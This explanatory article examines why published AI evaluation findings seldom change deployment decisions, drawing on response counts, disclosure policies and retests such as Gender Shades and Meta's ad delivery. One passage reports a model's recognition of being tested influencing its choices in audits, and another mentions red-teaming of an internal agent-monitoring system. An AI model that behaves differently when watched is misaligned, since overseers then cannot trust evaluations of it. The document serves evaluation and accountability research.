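# Why repeated published evaluation findings often fail to change AI deployment decisions

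## What counts as a finding, a deployment decision and a response

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or of how it behaves when people use it. Developers evaluate their own products, and universities, journalists, civil-society groups, specialist firms and government institutes evaluate them from outside. When results point to harm, the system often still goes on sale or stays in use with no visible change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of 179 serious findings about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). How much such a figure shows depends on what counts as a finding and as a response, and on whose decision the finding could have changed.

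### Kinds of finding

An evaluation finding is a stated result of testing an AI system. It is adverse if it points to a possible harm from an identifiable model or developer. "Chatbots sometimes invent sources" is not an adverse finding in this sense, because no particular developer is accountable for it.

Three kinds come up again and again. The examples of them here are invented.

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. Suppose a university team gives a hiring tool 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the tool ranks the CV with the Turkish name lower in 61% of pairs. The result is a rate, the test is close to ordinary use, and anyone with access to the tool can repeat it.

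Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. Suppose a tester spends a dozen messages persuading a bank's chatbot that she works in its fraud department, and the chatbot gives her another customer's address. One success proves that the flaw exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how often real attackers would find it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in its first year, notes that red-teamers usually try each scenario only once because the work takes so much expert time.

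A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. In one type, called a human uplift study, sixty volunteers with no laboratory training might plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, half using the model and half using a search engine. Suppose the model group gets 14 of 20 steps right on average and the search group gets 8. Evaluators must still judge what this result implies about the real weapon, and often they can conclude only that they cannot rule out the danger. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

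Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety evaluation" only for tests of whether a model did the right thing with a given input, not for tests of specific capabilities. A model may be able to do something dangerous but reliably refuse to do it, so it can have both a worrying capability result and a good refusal score.

### Who produces findings, and who hears of them

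Developers run most of the evaluations cited in their own model reports, the documents (also called system cards or model cards) that they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these reports and found that 68% were internal. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, internal teams usually assess what the model can do, then whether the safeguards are adequate, and outsiders may confirm or supplement either step. Companies that assess their own models have an obvious conflict of interest, which *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists among the main difficulties in deciding who should build the tests.

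Third-party evaluation is testing by a body other than the developer. The evaluator may be a specialist firm under contract to the developer or an academic with only an ordinary user account. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes even an outside firm as an "internal auditor" if it has a contractual relationship with the company it examines. It describes external auditors as choosing their own targets but struggling to get the information they need and risking retaliation from companies. Government institutes do not fit neatly into either category. The AI Security Institute tests models before release by arrangement with companies, and regards its results as a snapshot because the science is too young for it to certify a system as safe. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes outside tests as additional evidence for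 claims about capabilities and safeguards, a more limited role than deciding whether to release a model.

A published finding also differs from an internal warning, which is a result or worry that stays within the company, such as an engineer's memo or a contractor's confidential report. An internal warning can go straight to the person who decides, but nobody outside the company can press for an answer. A published finding reaches customers, regulators and rivals, but may never reach that person. Coordinated disclosure combines the two routes, with the tester telling the maker privately and setting a date for publication. In any case, the public sees only a selection of results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative results.

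### Decisions a finding could change

A deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict, delay, change, keep using or withdraw an AI system. A finding can also be relevant to decisions about training and regulation, which are separate from deployment decisions.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Findings usually available by then |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or alter training | The developer's research and safety leads | Internal tests on unfinished versions |
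| Use the model inside the company | The developer's management | Internal tests, rarely anything from outside |
| Release to the public | The developer's top executives | Internal tests, sometimes late third-party tests |
| Limit access or add safeguards | The developer, or a company hosting the model | Pre-release tests, then findings from users and researchers |
| Buy for a hospital or police force | Procurement officials and senior managers | Published findings, often about the underlying model and not the product on offer |
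| Regulate | Legislatures and regulators | Published findings and evidence submitted by interested parties |

The release decision can rest with very few people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that gave the decision to the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who would share it with the board and an oversight trust before going ahead. Software does much of the sorting of candidate versions earlier. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a "release gate" between training and deployment that tests each candidate version and controls which ones go forward. Somebody has to choose the gate's tests and pass marks, and a finding from any other test will not stop a release unless a person acts on it.

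Developers make some of these choices in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do if the tests give certain results. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework or law calls for action.

Outside findings tend to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, external evaluators often tested the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before public release. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators often get limited time, access and information. The AI Security Institute's early estimates were that a light automated check took one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting, while full expert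 red-teaming could take several weeks. If the launch is two weeks away, only the light check fits. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary users. These evaluators cannot start testing a new model until it is released and customers have begun to rely on it.

Internal use begins even earlier, often long before release. Embedded assessments are one attempt to evaluate it, by giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first to March 2026, when one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced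 a larger pilot, which is to put six people inside OpenAI for four months.

### The tested model and the served system

Evaluators usually report results for a model, but people use a system that combines the model with hidden instructions, content filters, search tools and software that routes each request. The provider can change any of these parts on any day. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase to mean changes that materially affect behaviour without public disclosure. A provider can make such a change without altering the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it. The same model can also behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own interface lacks.

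Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents of nine providers to see whether an outsider could trace a published safety result to the system on sale. Seven published quantitative safety metrics. Only Anthropic named a fixed, callable version as the one it had tested, and even there some dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions with the safeguards removed. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the served system matched the tested one. OpenAI reports GPT-5 results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated version produced them, while customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". One person did the scoring, with a co-author checking the evidence, so individual scores could be off. But *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed 13 providers and also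 found none that fully documented the link between the tested and served systems. Providing that link seems technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, which lets an evaluator check later that nothing has changed.

An evaluation can overstate the risk of a deployed system if it tested a stripped-down version that customers can't use, or understate it if the provider has loosened a filter since the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, therefore asks developers to state which tested versions were identical to the final one and which safeguards were active during the test.

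The same model may act differently in a test than in deployment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that, in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's review process linked the model's internal recognition of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

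A repeated finding is the same flaw in the same product, established by repeating the test after the first result was published. If the flaw is still there, the maker either did not try to fix it or tried and failed. A similar finding about a successor model is weaker evidence of neglect, because the maker may have fixed the old model and seen the flaw return with new training. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has published 78 model reports, mostly provides this weaker evidence because the firm runs its benchmarks on each new release. Product names do not reliably show whether two findings concern the same model. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while, by Abraham and Bucknall's count, the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

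### A ladder of responses

Take the bank chatbot that gave away an address. Its maker, the bank and the authorities could do any of the following, in rough order of how much each one constrains the product:

1. None. Nobody changes anything or comments.
2. Acknowledgement. The maker confirms the result and thanks the tester, and the chatbot stays as it was.
3. Partial fix. The maker blocks the story the tester told. A reworded story still works.
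4. Safeguard. The chatbot can no longer open any customer's record unless that customer has logged in.
5. Delay. The bank postpones the chatbot's launch in other countries until it passes a retest.
6. Withdrawal. The bank takes the chatbot out of service.
7. Binding rule. A regulator forbids all banks to connect chatbots to customer records without a login check.

A response on a higher rung is not always better. For this flaw, the login check may be exactly right and withdrawal an overreaction. The top rung is policy uptake, the use of a finding by a government or legislature. A government can act when the company has done nothing, and companies fairly often act when the government has not. Policy uptake ranges from a citation in a document to a binding order, so it does not always oblige anyone to do anything.

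A documented response is a specific change that a company publicly links to a finding, so a public thank-you alone would not qualify. The Belfer Center accepts model changes, new safeguards and access restrictions if the company explicitly attributes them to the finding.

### Three traps in judging "no effect"

The company may have acted without saying so. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety issues in pre-release tests and that the developers addressed these issues before release. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The number of findings without a documented response is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many went unaddressed than to an actual count.

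The company may also have acted for another reason. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool retires it four months after the bias audit. The audit may have prompted the decision, or sales may have been poor, or a replacement may have been due that month. Requiring explicit attribution, as the Belfer Center does, excludes such coincidences but misses more of the silent fixes. It also relies on the company's word, and a company may want to credit outside testers with a change it had already planned.

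The finding may also not have warranted action. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions from her training as a biologist: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? If a model answers exam questions about viruses, that result does not by itself support broader claims about what the model can do. The likelihood ratio is one measure of a result's strength. It is how much more probable the result is if the flaw exists than if it does not. If a test flags 90 of 100 flawed systems but also 45 of 100 sound ones, the ratio is 2, and a flag only doubles the odds that the flaw is real. Whether that justifies a delay depends on how likely the flaw was to begin with and how serious the harm and the effects of the delay would be. Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because acting early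 can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

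## How often companies and governments respond

The Belfer Center has made probably the most direct attempt to count responses to outside evaluations. Its researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They kept the 211 findings that were adverse, rested on empirical results and pointed to a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

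Only 25 of the 179 had a documented response that was specific and proportionate. The 154 without one make up 86.0%.

The hazards come from the developers' own frameworks, so a company cannot easily dismiss these findings as somebody else's concern. But those frameworks concentrate on severe harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, so the 86% is probably weak evidence of how companies treat bias audits. The count also leaves out developers' internal tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* describes visible outside evaluation as thin, because the same evaluators recur across developers and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Such an evaluator may report a problem privately and see it fixed before publishing anything, which may leave no adverse finding to count.

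The count also requires a response to be "proportionate", so a finding might count as unanswered if a developer made only a narrow patch for a broad flaw. Some of the 154 findings may therefore have received a partial response. Others may be too recent. Developers had at most about three months to respond publicly to a finding from August 2026 before the count came out in November, and retraining a model can take longer than that.

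### Whether no documented response means inaction

Most of the 154 can reasonably be treated as inaction. Announcing a fix takes little effort, since developers already publish a model report with most major releases and could name the finding and the change in one sentence. A company also benefits from telling customers that it has fixed a publicly known flaw. Inaction also has a precedent in earlier language software. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) recalls that Boucher and colleagues warned the makers of several commercial models about an attack that needed only one imperceptible change to a text's encoding. They received little response, and most providers did not introduce a fix at the time.

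Companies have reasons to fix flaws quietly. Describing a repair can help attackers find what it missed, and admitting that an outsider found a serious flaw can lead to lawsuits. Even a company willing to say which findings prompted a fix may find it hard to do so, because one round of retraining can address dozens of problems, some found by its own tests and some by other people's. Piao and colleagues note that some technical flaws may escape public reporting because vendors quietly fix them, and that much internal security work leaves no trace for outsiders to study. Pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes led to fixes of this kind.

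Developers would need to have silently and adequately fixed 65 of the 154 findings that have no documented response, or 42%, to have dealt with a bare majority of the 179. That is possible, but it is a lot of safety work to leave unmentioned. If they silently fixed half of the 154, then 77 significant findings, or 43% of the 179, still went without an adequate response. On the other hand, some of the 25 documented responses may be inadequate, because a company can announce a safeguard that does not work.

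The count is therefore strong evidence that customers, regulators and often the evaluators themselves cannot tell from public documents what became of a serious finding. It is only moderate evidence that the companies did not act. Without testing the products again, nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 154 flaws remain.

### Where an outsider can send a finding

Some findings may go unanswered because the company has no process for receiving them. Piao and colleagues looked for policies on reports of security flaws at 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. They searched company websites, the main platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) and the standard file in which many websites list a security contact.

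The researchers found a channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 64% of the vendors and found none at the other 36%. Most of the vendors with a channel paid for valid reports, a smaller group accepted reports without paying, and 21 gave little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, although about half of the companies that supply models did.

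A policy that mentions AI may still exclude the flaw in question. The table shows how many times vendors' policies listed certain flaws as in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in what the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
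| Jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security holes. They mostly excluded jailbreaks, a typical product of red-teaming. Among the vendors that gave reasons for excluding AI flaws, eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said the results were hard to reproduce, and two said they could not patch the flaw directly. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because complete mitigation "may be completely infeasible". Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its bounty programme to cover attacks on its safeguards.

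These exclusions affect many of the harms that reach the public. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they compared, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Some policies also lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

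Companies do not always act as their written policies suggest, though. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a policy that omits AI flaws, but it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, excluded AI problems from their formal programmes but offered another, unpaid way to report them. An "out of scope" label means that the tester is promised no reward and often no answer, but it does not prove that the company ignored the report.

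The policies were also changing quickly when the study ended. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, at least twenty did in 2024, and more than fifteen had done so in 2025 by August. The share of vendors that recognise AI flaws may well be higher now.

### Use of findings by governments

Governments used outside findings slightly more often than companies visibly responded to them. The Belfer Center documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one of these cases involved binding action.

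The 19% and the companies' 14% are not directly comparable, because the 211 findings include 32 that did not meet the criteria for significant risk, and because citing a finding in a policy document is much easier than adding a safeguard. The single binding case also doesn't mean that officials ignored the other findings, since for most of the period few governments had a law that let them order changes to a frontier model over a test result. Officials can also learn from a finding without citing it, or cite one that did not influence them. The Belfer Center, which compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food and transport, concludes that formal mechanisms for response and follow-up could make companies more consistent.

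### Audits that led to consequences

Binding action was less rare among older audits of the algorithms behind welfare, exam grades and advertising. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies that appeared at computing conferences from 2018 to 2022. They also examined audits from five other domains: journalism, civil society, law firms, government, and consultancies, including their corporate audits. For each domain, they looked for changes to the audited system, the company or wider institutions that followed directly from the audit. They counted even press coverage of a neglected harm, but still concluded that such effects were fairly uncommon. They did not calculate an overall response rate, so their results cannot be compared with the 86%.

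| Who did the audit | Main examples | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 341 conference studies | Often unclear; press coverage; occasional changes to a system |
| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to products |
| Civil-society groups | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Electronic Frontier Foundation | Court victories, moratoriums, abolition of some tools |
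| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | Withdrawal of government algorithms after Foxglove's campaigns; little public evidence for the other two |
| Government bodies | UK Information Commissioner's Office, US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Fines from the British regulator; standards from the American institute |
| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Mostly unclear |

Journalists' audits had the most visible effects. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Journalists also helped end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients.

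Lawyers achieved some equally concrete results. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to welfare for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, helped end the use of one algorithm that set A-level grades and another that sorted visa applications. In all three cases a public body was making decisions about particular people, who had something definite to challenge, whereas many findings about frontier models have no obvious claimant. If a test shows that a chatbot gives useful advice on making a virus more dangerous, the possible victims include almost everyone, but none of them has yet suffered a loss to sue over.

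Academic audits seldom made demands of this kind. Some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms, while "accountability" appeared in 14%. Word counts are a rough guide to purpose, but these fit the reviewers' judgement that many academics treated publication as the goal. Some academic audits were still followed by changes. The commercial facial-analysis products audited in *Gender Shades* later improved, and the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image models, withdrew it after an audit.

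Birhane and colleagues attribute the differences more to auditors' aims and allies than to their methods. Auditors whose work had consequences tended to name a target and ask it for something specific. They often worked with the people whom the system harmed, or reached a reporter or regulator who could keep up the pressure. Birhane and colleagues give less weight to the audit's timing and to whether the auditor had a contract with the company. Even with early access, internal auditors may fail to persuade their managers or may face retaliation for trying.

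One of the weaker cases is an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned the audit from ORCAA and defined its scope. Critics found the audit too general to support any particular demand. HireVue later announced that it would stop using facial analysis, but only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. The complaint looks like at least as good an explanation for the change as the audit, though a simple count could include this case as an audit that changed a product.

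The review by Birhane and colleagues also cannot show how much each feature shared by the successful audits contributed to their success. The features are plausible reasons, but the researchers had no comparison group of audits that named a target, made a clear demand and got nowhere. They selected prominent organisations and relied partly on auditors' own accounts, including Foxglove's reports of its victories. Campaigners and journalists may also choose cases in which they already expect a reaction. The review also misses effects that nobody publishes. Luminos.Law markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", so a client could have withdrawn a product on its advice without any public sign.

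### What listed companies tell investors

Investors could also press a company to act if they hear that something has gone wrong. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, examined whether publicly reported AI failures later appeared in American securities filings. They began with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports, and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307.

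For each incident, the researchers searched the annual and quarterly reports the company filed over the following twelve months, along with the shorter reports that companies file after significant events. The filings described only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in enough detail to identify what had happened. For another 3, the company reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly identifying the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same technology or type of harm, and for the remaining 22 they contained nothing related.

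The few disclosures mostly involved money or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment after it suspended and reorganised its driverless-car operation, Cruise. Most of the others arose from lawsuits or official investigations. This pattern fits the purpose of the filings, in which companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during these years, so the low number of disclosures is not evidence that they broke the law.

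Annual reports are weak evidence of whether companies fixed their products, because a company can correct a fault within a day and have no reason to mention it. Incidents also differ from evaluation findings because they happen in use, not in tests. The sample leaves out private companies, and Chincholikar and Chawla classed 215 of its 307 incidents as limited in severity. They found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often, but with only seven disclosures of any kind, the test could reliably detect a difference only if the rate for severe incidents was about seven times the rate for limited ones.

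The low count seems accurate. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and found no disclosures that their searches had missed. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents in the lawsuit-or-investigation group, but the total is between five and seven however those three are classified.

General warnings about AI have become common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about mitigation. Chincholikar and Chawla found 278 incidents after which the company's filings discussed AI risk only in general terms in the following months. The wording fitted both the technology and the harm in only 84 of these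 cases. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a disclosure of the event or of a related legal case.

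## Products tested again after a finding was published

Company filings and announcements seldom show whether a product still has a particular flaw, but a retest can. Researchers have followed four well-known products long enough to see what changed: face-analysis software, Facebook's housing advertisements, Google's image search and a hospital model that predicts sepsis. The first findings about all four attracted unusual attention, so these cases probably make companies look more responsive than they usually are.

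### Gender Shades

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that labels a photographed face as male or female. Their study, *Gender Shades*, covered products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The researchers had the same access as any developer who builds such software into an app.

Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark because light-skinned men dominated the face collections that researchers normally used. In one collection, only about one person in twenty had darker skin. A product could therefore do badly on dark-skinned women and still get a high score. The new benchmark consists of photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% are women and 46.4% have darker skin, as judged by a dermatologist. The researchers calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned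 women and lighter-skinned men. IBM's product mislabelled 12.1% of all faces, but its error rates for the worst and best groups differed by 34.4 percentage points.

Buolamwini and Gebru announced the results through coordinated disclosure, a practice they borrowed from software security. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to all three companies, leaving out the company names. *The New York Times* published the results with names on 9 February 2018, so the companies had about seven weeks to prepare. The researchers presented the paper at a conference on 24 February. IBM already had an update, and Buolamwini presented the update's results alongside the original ones.

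In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the benchmark again on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos, a small firm that had commented publicly on the original study.

| Product | Named in February 2018 | Error gap, May 2017 (points) | Error gap, August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
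| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.37 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

IBM released its new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, which were already low, hardly changed. The companies could not have trained their products on the benchmark photographs, because the researchers had not shared them. But the paper described the benchmark in enough detail for others to build a similar one, and IBM did. On its own version, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

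The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests, but can't prove, that naming companies made a difference. Nobody had run the benchmark on either product in 2017. Amazon's 31-point gap might have been 50 points then, which would mean it shrank by more than IBM's, or it might not have changed at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how fast the unnamed companies improved. They also did not pick these two companies at random, and five products are too few to average out differences between firms. IBM, which the study had named, still had a gap only about six points smaller than Kairos's.

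The evidence that the named companies reacted to *Gender Shades* is stronger. All three products improved most on the group the study had singled out, and they did so within eight months of the notice, though general progress in the industry could explain part of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, so these two cases count as documented responses.

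The companies made a narrow fix, one that removes the published fault but may leave similar faults in related uses of the product. The retest covered only gender labelling. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms from across the industry, including on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A more accurate gender label does not help someone whom the police wrongly match to a suspect. The repair also created a new problem, because IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

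Limits on police use came in June 2020, 28 months after the *New York Times* article. During mass protests for racial equality in the United States that month, IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft ruled out sales to police until Congress regulated the technology. Before then, Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to federal agencies, and shareholders had cited it in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. The protests look like the more immediate cause, because the companies had known the results for more than two years and Amazon had responded to a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union by defending the technology. The audit probably helped by giving critics a specific and well-documented complaint.

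### Facebook's housing advertisements

United States law prohibits racial discrimination in housing advertisements. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, placed housing advertisements on Facebook and chose not to show them to people with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook ran the advertisements, then banned the use of some of these categories for housing. When ProPublica repeated the test in November 2017, Facebook again approved rental advertisements that excluded African Americans and other protected groups.

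Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination through optimization* that even if Facebook had enforced that ban perfectly, advertisers could have got the same result with other options it still allowed. Facebook went further in 2019, when it settled a lawsuit and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender and certain kinds of location.

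All of these changes concerned targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. Facebook then decides which of those people see it, a stage called delivery. Each time Facebook could show a user an ad, it runs an automatic auction that takes into account the advertiser's bid and the ad's predicted relevance to that user. The US housing department sued Facebook in 2019 over discrimination in its advertising, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that delivery contributed to any discrimination.

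Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. In the main comparisons, they kept the target audience the same and changed only the content. Advertisements for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing advertisements reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others reached audiences that were about half Black. The budget also affected who saw the advertisements, because some users cost more to reach. With identical advertisements, very low budgets produced audiences over 55% male and high budgets produced audiences under 45% male.

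One experiment helped show where the skew came from. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but the file still contained the image data. Facebook still delivered the two kinds of advertisement to different audiences. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would be interested. Restricting advertisers' targeting could not remove a skew that arises this way.

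A later audit by Sapiezynski and others found a similar problem in the tools that let advertisers reach people who resemble their existing customers. These tools remained biased despite the measures required by the 2019 settlement. Facebook's parent company, Meta, did not agree to change ad delivery itself until its 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, which journalists' investigations had helped bring about.

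Under the settlement Meta built a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids while an advertisement is running. It compares each group's share of the impressions (the times the advertisement appears on a screen) with that group's share of all impressions among the people eligible to see it. The settlement defines the variance as half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

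If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, and the advertisement's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This means that 10% of impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of them by gender and 81.0% by estimated race. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months, but Meta pays Guidehouse and supplies the totals it checks, and Guidehouse doesn't run any advertisements of its own.

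Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They placed each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they used advertisements for things other than housing, such as a hair product, golf and university courses. In all 18 pairs where they measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5% with the system. Variance by gender changed little, mainly because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

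These figures probably make the system look slightly better than it is. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging delivery across the advertisements with the system on, which brings the baseline closer to those advertisements' results. The repair of housing delivery still seems real, because golf and a hair product aimed at Black women would normally attract very different audiences, and with the system on both ended up within ten points of the same racial mix.

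Meta also said that it had extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement does not cover. Imana and colleagues tried the hair-product advertisement under each label:

- With no label, 60–65% of the audience was Black.
- Labelled as credit or employment, 55–60% was Black.
- Labelled as housing, 43–44% was Black.

The variance stayed above 10% for the credit and employment labels. The comparison is useful because the company, the advertisement and supposedly the technology were the same, and the main known difference was that a court settlement set targets only for housing. But it is based on one advertisement shown to three audiences, so it doesn't establish how well the voluntary version works in general.

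Even the housing repair reduced the reach of advertisements. Across all the pairs, those with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching the same number of people cost advertisers 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. The researchers' alternative, which splits an advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

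Meta could also meet the settlement's terms with a repair that helps few people. The terms count impressions, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance. They also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Using data on political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of advertisements, which account for 78.9% of impressions. They did not find that Meta does this, but Guidehouse's routine calculation would not reveal it.

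### Gender in image search

Google's image search had a much simpler public history, with no lawsuit or settlement. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three online workers labelled the gender of the people in each image. The researchers dropped occupations with unclear results, such as "dishwasher", which mostly returned pictures of machines. They then compared the gender shares in the images for the remaining 45 occupations with US employment statistics.

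The average bias was modest. In an occupation that was half female, about 45% of the people pictured would be women, and male-dominated jobs looked slightly more male than they were. Some results were much further off. Women made up 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives, according to the University of Washington (2015), where two of the three researchers worked. Kay and colleagues also found that showing people altered sets of results shifted their estimates of how many women worked in an occupation by about 7% on average. People rated results more highly when they matched the stereotype, which gave Google a commercial reason to be careful about changing anything.

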